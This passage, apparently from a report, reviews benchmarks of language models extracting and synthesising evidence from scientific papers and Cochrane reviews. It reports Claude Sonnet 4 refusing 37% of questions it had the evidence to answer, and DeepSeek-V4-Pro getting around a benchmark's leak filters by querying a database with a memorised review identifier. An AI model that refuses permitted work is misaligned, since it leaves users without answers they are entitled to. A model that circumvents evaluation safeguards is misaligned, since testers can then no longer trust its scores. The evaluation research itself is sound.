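Most of Claude Opus 5's published mistakes are of this kind, with much of the answer correct. When asked to list the metrics in one section of a paper, it gave all four but added two from outside the section. It found two errors that the question writers had planted in a table but missed another. On a plot with a logarithmic scale, it read 0.0008 as 0.005.

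A model can also lose marks by never finishing its answer, because an empty response scores zero. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, on similar tasks, and its score rose from 40.0 to 45.3. It produced a final answer in 323 of 496 attempts before training and in 461 afterwards. Most of the gain seems to have come from finishing more often, since the average score on finished answers fell from about 61 to 49. That fall doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse at reading, because the extra answers were probably to harder questions.

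GPT-5.4-mini is the judge for just over half of the questions. To audit it, Wu and colleagues had a human expert rate 100 answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect, without seeing the judge's ratings or the names of the models. The expert and the judge agreed on 92 of the answers (95% interval about 85% to 96%). Their weighted kappa was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. This measure adjusts for chance agreement and penalizes disagreements between "correct" and "incorrect" more than those involving "partly correct".

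This agreement is good and probably enough for comparing models that are ten points apart, but it gives less reason to trust the 1.6-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The audit relied on one human expert, and the judge isn't given the papers, so it would repeat any mistake in the reference answer.

### What difficulty screening does to a score

How Wu and colleagues chose their questions also affects the comparison between tasks. They dropped every candidate question that four strong models all answered fully correctly. This makes sense for a test meant to rank strong models, because a question they all get right doesn't separate them. But it removes more questions from easy tasks than from hard ones, which brings the scores for different tasks closer together.

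Suppose, for example, that a newer model solves every question that the screening removed and half of those that remain.

| | Extraction | Combining papers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate questions | 100 | 100 |
| Removed because all four models solved them | 80 | 30 |
| Kept in the test | 20 | 70 |
| Kept questions that the newer model solves | 10 | 35 |
| Score on the screened test | 50% | 50% |
| Score on all candidates | 90% | 65% |

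The two tasks look equally hard on the screened test, although the model is 25 points better at one of them. So the small differences between groups in SciDocBench are weak evidence that, in ordinary use, combining papers is as easy as extracting facts.

The same reasoning gives a rough way to convert an overall score. If screening removed a share $r$ of the candidates, and a model scores $s$ on the rest and would solve everything removed, its score on all candidates is

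$$r + (1 - r)s$$

With $s$ at 62.6%, Claude Opus 5 would score 81% on all the candidate questions if screening removed half of them, and 93% if it removed four fifths. These are upper estimates, because even a strong model would miss a few of the removed questions. A reviewer's everyday questions may be easier than the candidates, because the experts were instructed to write questions that current models would find challenging.

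In *XL-DocBench*, the share of questions removed as too easy is known, at least for the last stage of screening. The team removed 585 (28%) of the 2,104 questions that human experts had approved. The best system scored 44.0% on the rest. Even if it had answered every removed question correctly, it would have scored only about 60% on all the approved questions.

Screening can also be unfair to the models used for it. SciDocBench includes only questions that at least one of its four screening models had failed. Two of those models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.5, also appear in its ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 finished nine points behind Claude Opus 5, and some of that gap may exist because no questions were chosen based on Claude Opus 5's failures.

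### From single facts to bound records

A different kind of experiment uses the same papers throughout and changes how many facts the answer must combine. Tan and D'Souza did this in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026), using 52 papers from five fields, including medicine, civil engineering and social science. All the papers report statistical associations, such as correlations.

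Suppose that one of the papers, Paper 3, reports a correlation between self-compassion and burnout of −0.31 among nurses and −0.12 among managers. A single-fact question might ask for the country or the sample size. A bound record joins several facts that belong to the same result, for example:

*Paper 3; self-compassion; burnout; Pearson correlation; nurses; −0.31*

If an assistant writes −0.12 in this record, the record is false, even though every item in it appears somewhere in the paper. Tan and D'Souza counted a record as correct only if it named the right paper and all its fields matched the reference. A third group of tasks required counts and means based on the extracted facts, such as the average sample size.

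The experiments tested the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 and the open-weight model Qwen3-VL. Each model received the papers from a field either all together or one at a time with a final step to merge the answers. The scores are F1, calculated on whole facts and records instead of words.

| Task | GPT-5.2, one at a time | GPT-5.2, together | Qwen3-VL, one at a time | Qwen3-VL, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
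| Study setting: single facts | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Study setting: bound records | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Study setting: counts and means | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Variables and results: single facts | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Variables and results: bound records | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Variables and results: counts and filters | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

Moving from single facts to bound records cut scores by about half or more in every column. This is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated tests, because the papers, models and human graders were the same.

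The effect of supplying the papers together is less clear. Qwen3-VL's average over all tasks fell from 0.35 to 0.18, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 0.28 to 0.24, and GPT-5.2 was better at single facts about the study setting when it had all the papers. One explanation is that a model that reads papers one at a time can lose facts it has already found when it merges its results. The two modes therefore differ in more than the amount of text. Tan and D'Souza also put the input at about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) per field, which seems far too short for nine to eleven full papers. Either that figure is wrong or the models received much less text than a reviewer would read.

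Tan and D’Souza describe four types of error. The examples in this table use the invented burnout study.

| Error | Example | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles | Burnout recorded as the predictor and self-compassion as the outcome | 688 of 4,430 wrong answers about pairs of variables (15.5%) |
| Mixed analyses | The managers' −0.12 recorded for the nurses | 518 of 2,403 wrong records (21.6%) |
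| Missing results | Only 10 of a paper's 40 correlations listed | Recall of 0.45 in papers with 1 to 5 results and 0.32 in papers with 31 or more |
| Errors carried into totals | One study left out, so that the average sample size is wrong | Only 20% of counts of studies with more than 100 participants were right |

Some of the swapped roles may not be errors. A correlation is the same in both directions, so which variable counts as the predictor can depend on how the reader understands the study. Tan and D'Souza point out that table headings and regression formulas often make the roles explicit. But one expert wrote all the reference records, and nobody independently annotated a sample, on the grounds that factual extraction doesn't require interpretation. The error rates among human reviewers in the previous section suggest that the records were worth checking. A second annotator would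 also have shown how often two experts assign the roles differently.

A more serious conflict concerns the fullest records, which join both variables, the method, any conditions and the effect size. Tan and D'Souza report an F1 of 0.00 for these records, for both models and in both input modes. Yet their error analysis gives recall of 0.32 to 0.45 (see the table above) for what appears to be the same task with papers supplied one at a time. With a recall of 0.32, F1 would round to 0.00 only if precision were below about 0.25%, or roughly 400 wrong records for every correct one. The reference contains 1,147 effect sizes, so the models would have had to produce well over 100,000 records, but the error analysis counts only 4,430 wrong answers across three tasks.

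The most likely explanation is that the two figures are based on different definitions of a match, perhaps with the recall figures counting records with a wrong effect size as matches. Both could then be right, but the headline result that models extract full records "with near-zero reliability" would depend heavily on the matching rule, as the exact-match scores did in the brain-imaging study. The fall in scores from single facts to simpler records doesn't depend on this. Pairs of variables scored 0.26, and pairs with their statistical method scored 0.21.

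### How small errors add up

Totals go wrong so often because they need nearly every fact behind them to be right. A meta-analysis of ten trials, for example, might use six numbers from each: the mean, standard deviation and number of people in both groups. That makes 60 numbers. If an assistant gets each one right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the chance of getting all $n$ right is $p^n$. With 99% accuracy per number, that is

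$$0.99^{60} = 0.55$$

So an assistant that sounds almost perfect would deliver a fully correct dataset only slightly more than half the time.

| Accuracy per fact | All of 6 facts right | All of 20 right | All of 60 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 36% | 5% |
| 99% | 94% | 82% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

To get all 60 right 95% of the time, the assistant would need an accuracy of 99.91%, or about one error in 1,200 facts.

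The independence assumption often fails because errors have common causes. If the software that converts a PDF to text scrambles a table, the assistant may misread all six numbers from that trial. Suppose errors always affect whole trials, and 1% of trials go wrong. The accuracy per number is still 99%, but the chance that all 60 are right is now $0.99^{10}$, or 90%. The average number of errors is the same, but they are concentrated in fewer datasets, each with at least one whole trial wrong.

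An assistant that gets 99% of facts right could get anywhere from 40% to 99% of datasets fully correct, depending on how its errors cluster. The share is 40% if no two errors fall in the same dataset, and 99% if every dataset with an error has all 60 facts wrong. A tester should therefore count the fully correct datasets directly instead of calculating their number from the accuracy per fact.

The results from Tan and D'Souza suggest that errors cluster. Predictors alone had an F1 of 0.37 and outcomes alone 0.42. If F1 were a probability and the errors were independent, pairs would score about 0.16, but they scored 0.26. This is only a rough check, because F1 is not a probability. Similarly, raising the F1 for sample size, 0.66, to the tenth power predicts that a count of how many of ten papers had more than 100 participants would be right about 2% of the time. It was right 20% of the time.

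That count is also fairly insensitive to mistakes. An assistant that misreads a sample size of 5,417 as 5,147 will still correctly count the study as having a sample larger than 100, though the mean will be wrong. Some errors don't affect the conclusion. In the three exercise trials, confusing the 260 people randomised in Trial B with the 256 who took the final test wouldn't change the pooled estimate, because its weights come from the standard errors.

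Checking the facts before combining them can keep errors out of the result. If a checker finds and corrects 90% of the errors without adding new ones, accuracy on each number rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance that all 60 are right rises from 55% to 94%. A checker that makes many of the same mistakes as the assistant helps much less. In the study of knee surgery from the previous section, GPT-5.2 failed on 56 fields and Gemini 3 Pro failed on 45 of those, so as a checker it could have corrected at most 11 of the 56, or 20%. At that rate, the chance of 60 correct numbers rises only to 62%.

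Some checks don't need a second reader. If the paper on Trial C reports its 95% interval of −0.57 to 2.57, a program can divide the width, 3.14, by 3.92 to get the standard error of 0.8, and flag the error if an assistant has attached Trial B's 0.5 to Trial C. Such checks have to come before pooling, because a reviewer who sees only the final estimate will probably find 0.85 points as plausible as 0.64.

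### Testing whether a question needs every paper

Experiments on combining papers work only if each question needs all of its papers. A question can cite three papers and still be answerable from one. Removing the papers one at a time shows whether the same answer can still be reached. The table shows this test with Trial C from the exercise example.

| Question | Answer from all three trials | Answer without Trial C | Needs Trial C? |
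|---|---|---|---|
| Which trials had a significant result? | Trial A | Trial A | No |
| What is the pooled benefit, to one decimal place? | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| What is the pooled benefit, to two decimal places? | 0.85 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Is the pooled result statistically significant? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How many people took the final test in all? | 420 | 320 | Yes |

Whether a paper is necessary can depend on rounding and on the scoring rule. The code that marks *XL-DocBench* accepts numbers within 5% of the reference. Because 0.80 is about 5.9% below 0.85, a question about the pooled benefit would only just pass the test for whether a paper is necessary under that rule.

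*XL-DocBench* used a removal test when building its questions. A language model wrote each candidate question $q$ from a set $U$ of chapters or sections, which could come from different documents. The team kept the question only if

$$q \text{ is not answerable from } U \setminus \{u\} \quad \text{for every } u \in U$$

that is, if removing any one section made it unanswerable. A model judge made this decision. Another filter gave the judge only the question, with no documents, and removed anything it could answer from general knowledge or from clues in the wording. This no-documents filter rejected more candidates than any other.

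The removal test works on whole chapters or sections, and the paper states that passing it does not prove that every page is necessary. The automatic process proposed an average of 9.1 pages of evidence per question, but when 194 experts later went through the documents, they marked an average of 2.3. They marked only one page for 416 of the final 1,519 questions (27%), although the automatic process was designed to produce questions that needed several sections. A test builder who relied on the model judge alone would have greatly overestimated how much evidence the questions needed.

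The label "cross-document" needs the same caution. The team based each of these 165 questions on more than one document, but the marked evidence may be concentrated in just a few of those documents, while others might contribute only a definition or background.

For questions about research papers, the test is simple enough to run on every item. An item that cites three papers needs five conditions: all three papers, each of the three possible pairs, and no papers. The model should answer correctly with all three papers, because otherwise a failure with one missing means little. Running each condition several times would help expose lucky guesses. It would also be sensible for a person to check any item that a model answers correctly with a paper missing.

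Researchers can also remove evidence to test whether models abstain. For *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 questions about invented companies and products, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They then made a second version of each by removing the passages with the answer and leaving in related but useless ones. The abstention test combined these second versions with six questions about contradictory or incomplete passages.

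Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, had the best abstention score, 97% in English, but it also refused to answer 37% of the English questions for which it had all the evidence. GPT-5 scored 93% and refused only 9% of the questions it had the evidence to answer. The test needs both versions of each question because a model that refused everything would get a perfect abstention score.

Refusals can also distort an overall score. In *XL-DocBench*, about 14% of the questions have no answer in the documents. GPT-5.2, working from page images, recognised 88% of these and scored 22.9% overall, so more than half of its correct answers were refusals.

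### Are several papers harder than one?

Spreading the evidence over several documents doesn't by itself seem to make questions much harder when the sources are supplied. *XL-DocBench* gives scores on single-document and cross-document questions for 27 combinations of model and method.

| System | Single document | Several documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extracted text | 36.6% | 43.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extracted text | 40.1% | 37.6% |
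| GPT-5.4 with SimpleDoc, a page-search tool | 44.1% | 43.0% |

Thirteen of the 27 did better on the questions about several documents, and 14 did worse. GPT-5.4's apparent six-point advantage may not be real, because with only 165 such questions the margin of error is about eight points. The two groups also contain different questions, most of which are not about research papers.

Itai and colleagues report something similar for short passages. On the 12 questions that required joining two or three sources, GPT-5 scored 83% in English, compared with 74% on reasoning questions and 84% on table-reading questions. GPT-4.1 got all 12 right in English and ten in Japanese. The groups overlap because one question can test two abilities, and 12 questions are too few to detect a small difference. Still, a large drop in accuracy from using two sources instead of one should have been visible.

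Keeping track of a complete set does seem hard. In *XL-DocBench*, no system scored above 37% on ranking items, checking coverage or finding what one set contains and another lacks. The best scores were higher on questions about what would follow if a fact were changed (55%) and on combining values (51%). This fits the missing results that Tan and D'Souza found in papers with many correlations. An assistant might compare two trials well but omit a trial when listing all those that measured memory.

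The newest of these results don't measure that ability at the scale of a real review. The cross-document questions in SciDocBench, which tested models released as late as the summer of 2026, use two to four papers each. Wu and colleagues themselves note that a literature review may cover dozens. If errors were independent, a model that extracted everything correctly from 95% of papers would make no errors across four papers 81% of the time, but across 40 papers only 13% of the time.

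## Tests against the conclusions of published reviews

A finished systematic review provides reference answers for synthesis as well as extraction. Its authors have already weighed the included studies and stated what they show together, so an experimenter can give a model the same studies and check whether it reaches the same conclusion. The model doesn't have to search for studies, but it does have to decide what follows from conflicting results and a flawed study, which was the difficulty with the three exercise trials.

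### From 100 reviews to 284 questions

MedEvidence, which Polzak, Lozano and colleagues introduced in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), applies this design to 100 Cochrane reviews. The team started with reviews published between January 2014 and April 2024 and kept those with at most 12 references to included studies, all with abstracts in PubMed. Three annotators with graduate training then read the main results in each review's abstract and turned individual statements into questions about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another.

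The result was 284 questions based on 329 articles. The model receives the full text of an article where the licence allows it (114 articles) and otherwise only the abstract. Its answer must fall into one of five classes:

| Answer | When the annotators used it |
|---|---|
| Higher | The reviewers reported an increase, even with a qualifier such as "may" |
| Lower | The reviewers reported a decrease, with or without a qualifier |
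| No difference | The reviewers reported no difference, or no significant difference |
| Uncertain effect | The reviewers analysed the data but were too unsure to draw a conclusion |
| Insufficient data | The reviewers found too little data to analyse |

The annotators also checked whether the supplied text was enough to answer each question. They called a study valid if it gave numbers for both groups and some statistical detail about the difference between them. They kept a question only if valid studies carried at least 75% of the weight in the review's meta-analysis.

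This rule is sensible, but it can keep a question that the model can't answer from the supplied text. In the exercise example, Trial A carries 15% of the weight, Trial B 61% and Trial C 24%. If Trial C's abstract left out its result, the other two trials would still carry 76%, so the question would stay in the test. Reviewers who pooled all three trials would report a benefit, but the pooled result of A and B alone is not statistically significant, so a model could interpret the supplied text correctly and still get the question wrong.

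### The 2025 scores

Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models, all from 2025 or earlier. DeepSeek V3 had the highest accuracy, 62.4% (95% interval 56.4% to 68.5%), followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the pattern of errors is now more useful than the scores.

Models should be compared with people rather than with a perfect score. In the conference version of the paper, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to answer under a time limit. The best clinician scored below 75%, so the best model was at most about 12 points behind. A Cochrane team that spends a year on a review should score higher than both.

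Formatting explains some of the low scores. Eight of the 24 models gave an answer in the required form less than 60% of the time. DeepSeek V3 correctly answered "lower" in one case but lost the mark because it had put asterisks around the word to make it bold. But on average only 58% of the validly formatted answers were right, so wrong answers were a bigger problem than formatting for most models.

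The number of studies doesn't seem to be that problem. Accuracy showed no clear trend with the number of sources, and no model reached 60% even on questions with a single source. This fits the *XL-DocBench* results in the previous section, where spreading evidence over several documents did not by itself make questions much harder.

### Repeating what a study reports

The published errors below show more clearly what went wrong. The first comes from the conference version. The other three are DeepSeek V3's answers to questions that all 24 models got wrong.

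| Question | Reviewers | Model | How the reviewers reached their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do more people survive if untrained bystanders give CPR without pausing for rescue breaths? | Higher survival | No difference | They pooled three trials, none significant alone, and found a risk ratio of 1.21 (1.01 to 1.46) |
| Does methylphenidate change fatigue compared with placebo? | No difference | Lower fatigue | They compared the two groups' improvements directly |
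| Does daily testing of school contacts change COVID-19 infections compared with self-isolation? | Uncertain effect | No difference | They noted missing test results and a wide interval |
| Does a surgical drain change the rate of lymphocysts, a build-up of fluid? | No difference | Uncertain effect | They pooled two trials that seemed to disagree |

The CPR error is vote counting, the method from the first section that treats three non-significant results as evidence of no effect. In the subtler fatigue error, DeepSeek V3 repeated a claim by the trial's authors, who had compared each group with its own starting point and found a significant improvement with the drug but not with placebo. This doesn't establish that the drug beat the placebo, because the placebo group also improved and the two improvements might not differ significantly.

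In the school example, the review relied on one study, whose full text was available, so DeepSeek V3's mistakes are hard to explain by limited access or the difficulty of combining studies. Test results were missing for about a fifth of the schools, which the model didn't mention. It also answered about infections with symptoms, although the question covered all infections.

The models did worst overall on the "uncertain effect" class, which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference". The two answers have different consequences for a patient, because "no difference" suggests that the choice of treatment doesn't matter for that outcome, while "uncertain effect" means that nobody yet knows whether it does.

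Some of that confusion is in the reference answers, though, because the annotators based their labels on the reviewers' wording. Suppose a review pools only Trials A and B and estimates that exercise improves memory by 0.80 points, with an interval of −0.08 to 1.68. One careful team might write that exercise "may improve" memory, another that there was "no significant difference", and a third that the effect is uncertain. MedEvidence would record three different correct answers for the same numbers.

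The weakness is probably still real, since it also appears in tests that don't use these five labels. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, examined 20 logs of AI agents that had searched the web and written a conclusion. Eighteen logs contained synthesis failures, such as overstating the certainty of evidence described as "very uncertain" or inventing an effect size. Only six had problems finding or choosing sources.

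Telling a model to be sceptical doesn't reliably fix this. In a second prompt, Polzak and colleagues asked each model to act as a Cochrane author, describe each study's design and population, and grade the evidence. Five of the weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%, and models still did worse when the evidence was weak.

### When the studies disagree with the review

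DeepSeek V3's accuracy on MedEvidence varied widely with source agreement, the share of a question's studies that individually support the review's answer. The model was right 92% of the time when all the studies agreed with the review and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models, unlike experts, struggle to judge the quality of evidence.

However, DeepSeek V3 also produced the agreement labels. The team gave it the question and one study at a time, and counted the study as agreeing if the model's answer matched the review's. A study that DeepSeek V3 misread therefore counted as disagreeing, even if a human reader would have seen that it agreed.

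The problem is worst for questions with only one study, because the labelling task and the test are almost the same. Suppose there are 50 such questions and the model gets 28 right. If it answers the same way both times, those 28 go into the "full agreement" group and the other 22 into the "no agreement" group. Accuracy is then 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. Conflict between studies can't explain this gap, because each question has only one study. The comparison only separates questions that are easy for the model from those that are hard for it.

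The 41% might also show some ability to combine studies, since picking one of the five answers at random would be right 20% of the time. If the labels are right, no single study in that group pointed to the review's answer, as in the CPR example, where the benefit appeared only when the studies were pooled. But the 41% could also reflect answers that changed between the labelling and the test.

So the gap between 92% and 41% is weak evidence about how DeepSeek V3 handles conflict. The same trend in other models is somewhat better evidence, because they didn't label the studies. But models tend to make the same mistakes, as the brain-imaging and knee-surgery studies found, so if DeepSeek V3 misread a study, the others probably did too. The 2026 version includes a human evaluation of the labels but still calculates the headline figures from DeepSeek V3's labels.

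Cochrane reviewers use a framework called GRADE to rate their certainty in each finding from high to very low, which provides a check that doesn't depend on any model. The models' accuracy rose steadily with these ratings. This supports the idea that models have trouble with weak evidence, but it partly overlaps with the earlier finding, because questions with uncertain or insufficient answers are concentrated at the low ratings.

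A cleaner experiment would leave out the single-study questions and have two people label each remaining study without seeing any model's answer. It would then compare accuracy only among questions with the same correct answer, such as "lower". If accuracy still fell as disagreement between the studies rose, that disagreement would be a much more likely cause.

### Judging a study without pooling it

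A model can reach a wrong conclusion by appraising studies poorly or by pooling them poorly, and a single answer such as "higher" doesn't show which. The source-quality task in *LABBench2*, the biology test from the previous section, tests only appraisal. Laurent and colleagues built it from 100 open-access systematic reviews, which list the studies the reviewers rejected and why. For each of the 150 questions, the model receives a research question and the identifier of a rejected study, and must say why the reviewers excluded it.

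The answer requires no arithmetic or comparison with other studies. The model also gets no checklist, since Laurent and colleagues wanted to test whether it could find the decisive problem by itself. They checked every item to make sure an expert could answer it from the research question and the study's design.

The task still mixes judging a study's relevance with judging its reliability. Reviewers often exclude a study because it doesn't fit their question, for instance because it enrolled children when they wanted adults, but the study may be excellent. They would normally include a study like Trial C, rate its risk of bias as high and then decide how much to rely on it. A model could do well on exclusions without being able to make that decision.

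The test has two other limits. The question reveals that the reviewers rejected the study, so a model that finds fault with everything is at no disadvantage. Adding studies that the reviewers accepted would address this. Reviewers may also record only one reason when several apply, so a model that names another valid reason could lose the mark unless the answer key lists every defensible reason.

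A tester could use the exercise trials to check appraisal and pooling separately by asking three questions. The first is what is wrong with Trial C. In the second, the tester states that Trial C is at high risk of bias and asks for the pooled result without it. In the third, the tester asks for an overall conclusion without giving any help. A model that passes only the second can pool but not appraise. One that passes only the first two can do both, but doesn't use its appraisal when reaching an overall conclusion.

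### Is the review's conclusion the right answer?

All of these tests treat a published conclusion as correct, but the reviewers sometimes had information that the model lacked. They may have read full papers where the model gets only abstracts, and review teams sometimes obtain unpublished data from a trial's authors. In the fatigue example, the abstract gave no figures for the placebo group, so a model with only the abstract couldn't have made the reviewers' comparison. At best, it could have pointed out that the comparison was missing.

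In MedEvidence, the strongest models usually did somewhat better with full texts than with abstracts alone, and DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 points. Many of the weakest models did worse with full texts, probably because they handled long inputs badly.

Experts also disagree about what a review supports. Jung and colleagues score a conclusion by splitting it into single facts and checking each against the review. Two doctors independently labelled a sample of these facts. They agreed only 69% of the time on whether the review supported, contradicted or did not support a model's statement, and 83% of the time on whether a model's answer covered a fact from the review. They disagreed, for example, over whether a text about the benefits of more intensive rehabilitation supports the claim that additional rehabilitation "may provide" benefits.

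*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) also found variation in numerical results when it compared models' reanalyses of single studies with those of human analysts. The human analysts did not all get the same effect size from the same study, and the models' estimates varied between runs in a broadly similar pattern. A test of a pooled estimate could therefore accept any value that a defensible analysis produces, such as 0.80, 0.85 or 1.00 in the exercise example.

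Accepting several answers makes a lucky guess more likely when there are only a few options. With two accepted answers out of five, a random guess is right 40% of the time instead of 20%. A test builder should accept a second answer only where independent experts have defended it, and report how many items have more than one accepted answer. Another option is to give each answer credit in proportion to the share of experts who chose it.

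Reviews also go out of date, as the changed Cochrane verdicts in the study by Vladika and colleagues showed. This matters less when the test supplies the studies, because the correct answer then depends only on them. But a model might base its answer on a later, larger trial, and the test would mark that answer wrong even though it would be better advice for a patient. Test designers should therefore state in the question that the answer must rely only on the supplied studies.

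### Has the model already read the review?

Conversely, a model can get the right answer because it read the review in training. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) turned more than 8,500 Cochrane abstracts into questions answered "yes", "no" or "not enough evidence". GPT-5 got 67.8% right without any documents. That is higher than any model scored on MedEvidence with the studies supplied, though the two tests have different questions and answer options.

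"Yes" was the correct answer to 61% of the questions, which makes this result less impressive. GPT-4o-mini's 60.3% was no better than always answering "yes". GPT-5 was clearly doing more than that, since it also got 65% of the "no" questions right, but it correctly identified only 37% of the cases where there wasn't enough evidence.

Its accuracy rose from 59% for reviews with fewer than 10 citations to 79% for those with more than 100. This is consistent with models remembering reviews that other texts discuss often, but famous reviews may also have clearer answers. Memory would mostly raise scores, so it can't explain the failures in MedEvidence, but it would make a high score from a newer model hard to interpret.

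The obvious remedy is to use reviews published after the model's training data ends. Jung and colleagues did this with SciConBench, a collection of 9,214 questions from Cochrane reviews that they update every month. Their main test used 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest training cut-off among the eight systems they originally tested. The systems had to find the evidence on the web and write a one-paragraph conclusion.

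The web is a second source of leaks, because an agent can find the review there. Jung and colleagues therefore also ran a "clean-room" version that blocks Cochrane's website, pages that mention Cochrane or the review's title, and search results published after the review. In a check of 150 search results and pages, these filters caught about 97% of the leaks, and about 7% of what they blocked was harmless.

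To score a conclusion, Jung and colleagues combine two measures into an F1. Recall is the share of the review's facts that the answer covers. Precision also penalises contradictions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{N}\left(1 - \frac{C}{N}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of facts in the answer, $S$ the number that the review supports and $C$ the number that it contradicts. If an answer has ten facts, of which the review supports six and contradicts two, its precision is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. True statements that aren't in the review also lower the score.

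| System | No web access | Open web | Review blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |

Blocking the review lowered the F1 of every system tested, by 0.020 to 0.172. Much of o3-deep-research's lead on the open web evidently came from finding the answer in the review. Some of the drop may have another cause, since trial reports often cite Cochrane reviews and the filter would block those reports too.

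The comparison between the first and last columns is more surprising. None of the three models with a score in both columns did measurably better with web access but the review blocked than with no web access. Either they made poor use of the studies they found, or they could already guess a good part of the conclusion. Cochrane often updates old reviews, so a model may remember an earlier version with much the same conclusion even if the new one appeared after its training.

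Newer models have scored higher. By October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had reached an F1 of 0.411 with the review blocked, well above the best of the original eight. No model exceeded 0.49 on precision, recall or F1 in that setting. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when Jung and colleagues submitted them as answers. That score is a rough ceiling, though another expert team writing independently would presumably score lower.

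However, a fixed set of recent reviews becomes dated as new models are released. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model added later, got around the filters by querying a database with a review's identifier, which it had memorised. Jung and colleagues closed that loophole, but a model that has memorised a review's identifier may also have memorised its conclusion. The monthly updates help only if testers choose a new sample for each new model.

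Reviews whose conclusion changed in an update would make particularly good test items, because a model that answers from memory would tend to give the old conclusion, while one that reads the new studies should give the new one. Such reviews would be rarer than ordinary ones, and a tester would need to confirm that new evidence caused the change, since reviewers sometimes only reword a conclusion.

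### Altering the studies

A tester can also change the studies so that a conclusion the model remembers no longer fits them. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) gave seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the abstracts behind 81 published meta-analyses and asked for a conclusion to each. Three model judges scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 for agreement with the published one. In another version of the test, the team reversed the factual claims in every abstract.

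| Gemini 2.5 Flash received | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Only the title | 2.10 |
| Only the title, with step-by-step reasoning | 2.90 |
| The correct abstracts | 3.16 |
| The reversed abstracts | 1.01 |

The correct abstracts raised the model's score by only about a quarter of a point over what it achieved with the title and its own knowledge. Five of the other six models gained more, up to 0.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had helped select the test by rating whether the abstracts supported each conclusion, and this may have favoured it.

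When given reversed abstracts, all seven models scored about 1, lower than when given only a title. Ha and colleagues see this as a serious weakness, because the models accepted false evidence and wrote fluent conclusions from it. The concern is fair for a doctor whose search tool returns bad papers.

The same result is reassuring as a check for memorised answers, though. A model that ignored the abstracts and recited the published conclusion would have kept a high score, so the models evidently used what they read. Testers want this when the question is about the supplied studies. It is also hard to say what a good reader should do when every source agrees on something false, beyond noting that the claim contradicts other knowledge.

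Changing one flaw would test appraisal better than reversing everything. A tester could write a second version of Trial C in which 20 people leave each group because they have moved away. The numerical result stays the same, but the second version deserves more trust. A model that draws the same conclusion from both versions hasn't taken the dropouts into account, however well it remembers the literature.

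### Pooled estimates and certainty ratings

A test could avoid some of the trouble with verbal labels by comparing numbers, which several systems from 2026 produce. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that calculate effect sizes, pool them and measure how much the studies differ. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a way to test such systems, using 422 meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals and a shared collection that mixes the eligible studies with plausible but ineligible ones. They evaluate each stage separately, so that a missed study isn't mistaken for a pooling error, and conclude that existing systems still fall short.

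When models reanalysed single studies, their estimates were closer to the published effect sizes than to the human analysts' results. The models may have followed the published methods more closely than the analysts did, or they may have partly reproduced the results from their training data. The second possibility suggests caution even when a model's numbers match the published ones. Researchers could help distinguish the two explanations by changing the data slightly and checking whether the estimate changes by the right amount.

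There is less evidence on certainty ratings. When Wang and Chen asked GPT-5 to choose among five levels of evidence quality for the Cochrane questions, it was right 38.8% of the time. It was given only the question, so this mostly tested memory. A fair test would supply the studies, because a GRADE rating depends on factors such as risk of bias, the width of the confidence interval and how far the studies agree. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system built on older Claude models, produces partly automated GRADE ratings. Its developers were still checking it against published Cochrane reviews, which they consider essential before routine use.

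Wang and Chen also had a model rate the evidence behind American Heart Association recommendations on a scale from 1 to 5. The model put the categories in roughly the right order, averaging just over 4 for recommendations based on several good trials. But it gave those based on limited data or expert opinion between 3.6 and 3.8, so a doctor who saw only the rating would think the weakest evidence was nearly as good as the strongest.

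## Expert rubrics and model judges for long written syntheses

People who use a research assistant usually want a few paragraphs on what the studies show, not one verdict from a list of five. Exact match can't score those paragraphs, because two experts who read the same three trials would word their summaries differently. Counting shared words doesn't work either, because changing one word can reverse a conclusion while barely affecting the score. For example, an assistant might write that the two sound trials "can rule out no effect" where the reference answer has "cannot".

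Test builders therefore use a rubric, a list of requirements for a good answer. A person or a model judge checks the answer against each requirement separately. For a synthesis, the requirements usually concern whether the answer covers the important studies, is accurate, supports its claims with citations, and handles disagreement and weak evidence properly.

### Marking two answers about the three trials

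Suppose two assistants answer the question of what the three exercise trials show together.

Answer 1: "Three trials tested the programme, on 64, 260 and 140 people. The exercise group did better by 2.0 points in Trial A, 0.5 in Trial B and 1.0 in Trial C. Pooling all three gives a benefit of 0.85 points (95% interval 0.08 to 1.61), so the programme works."

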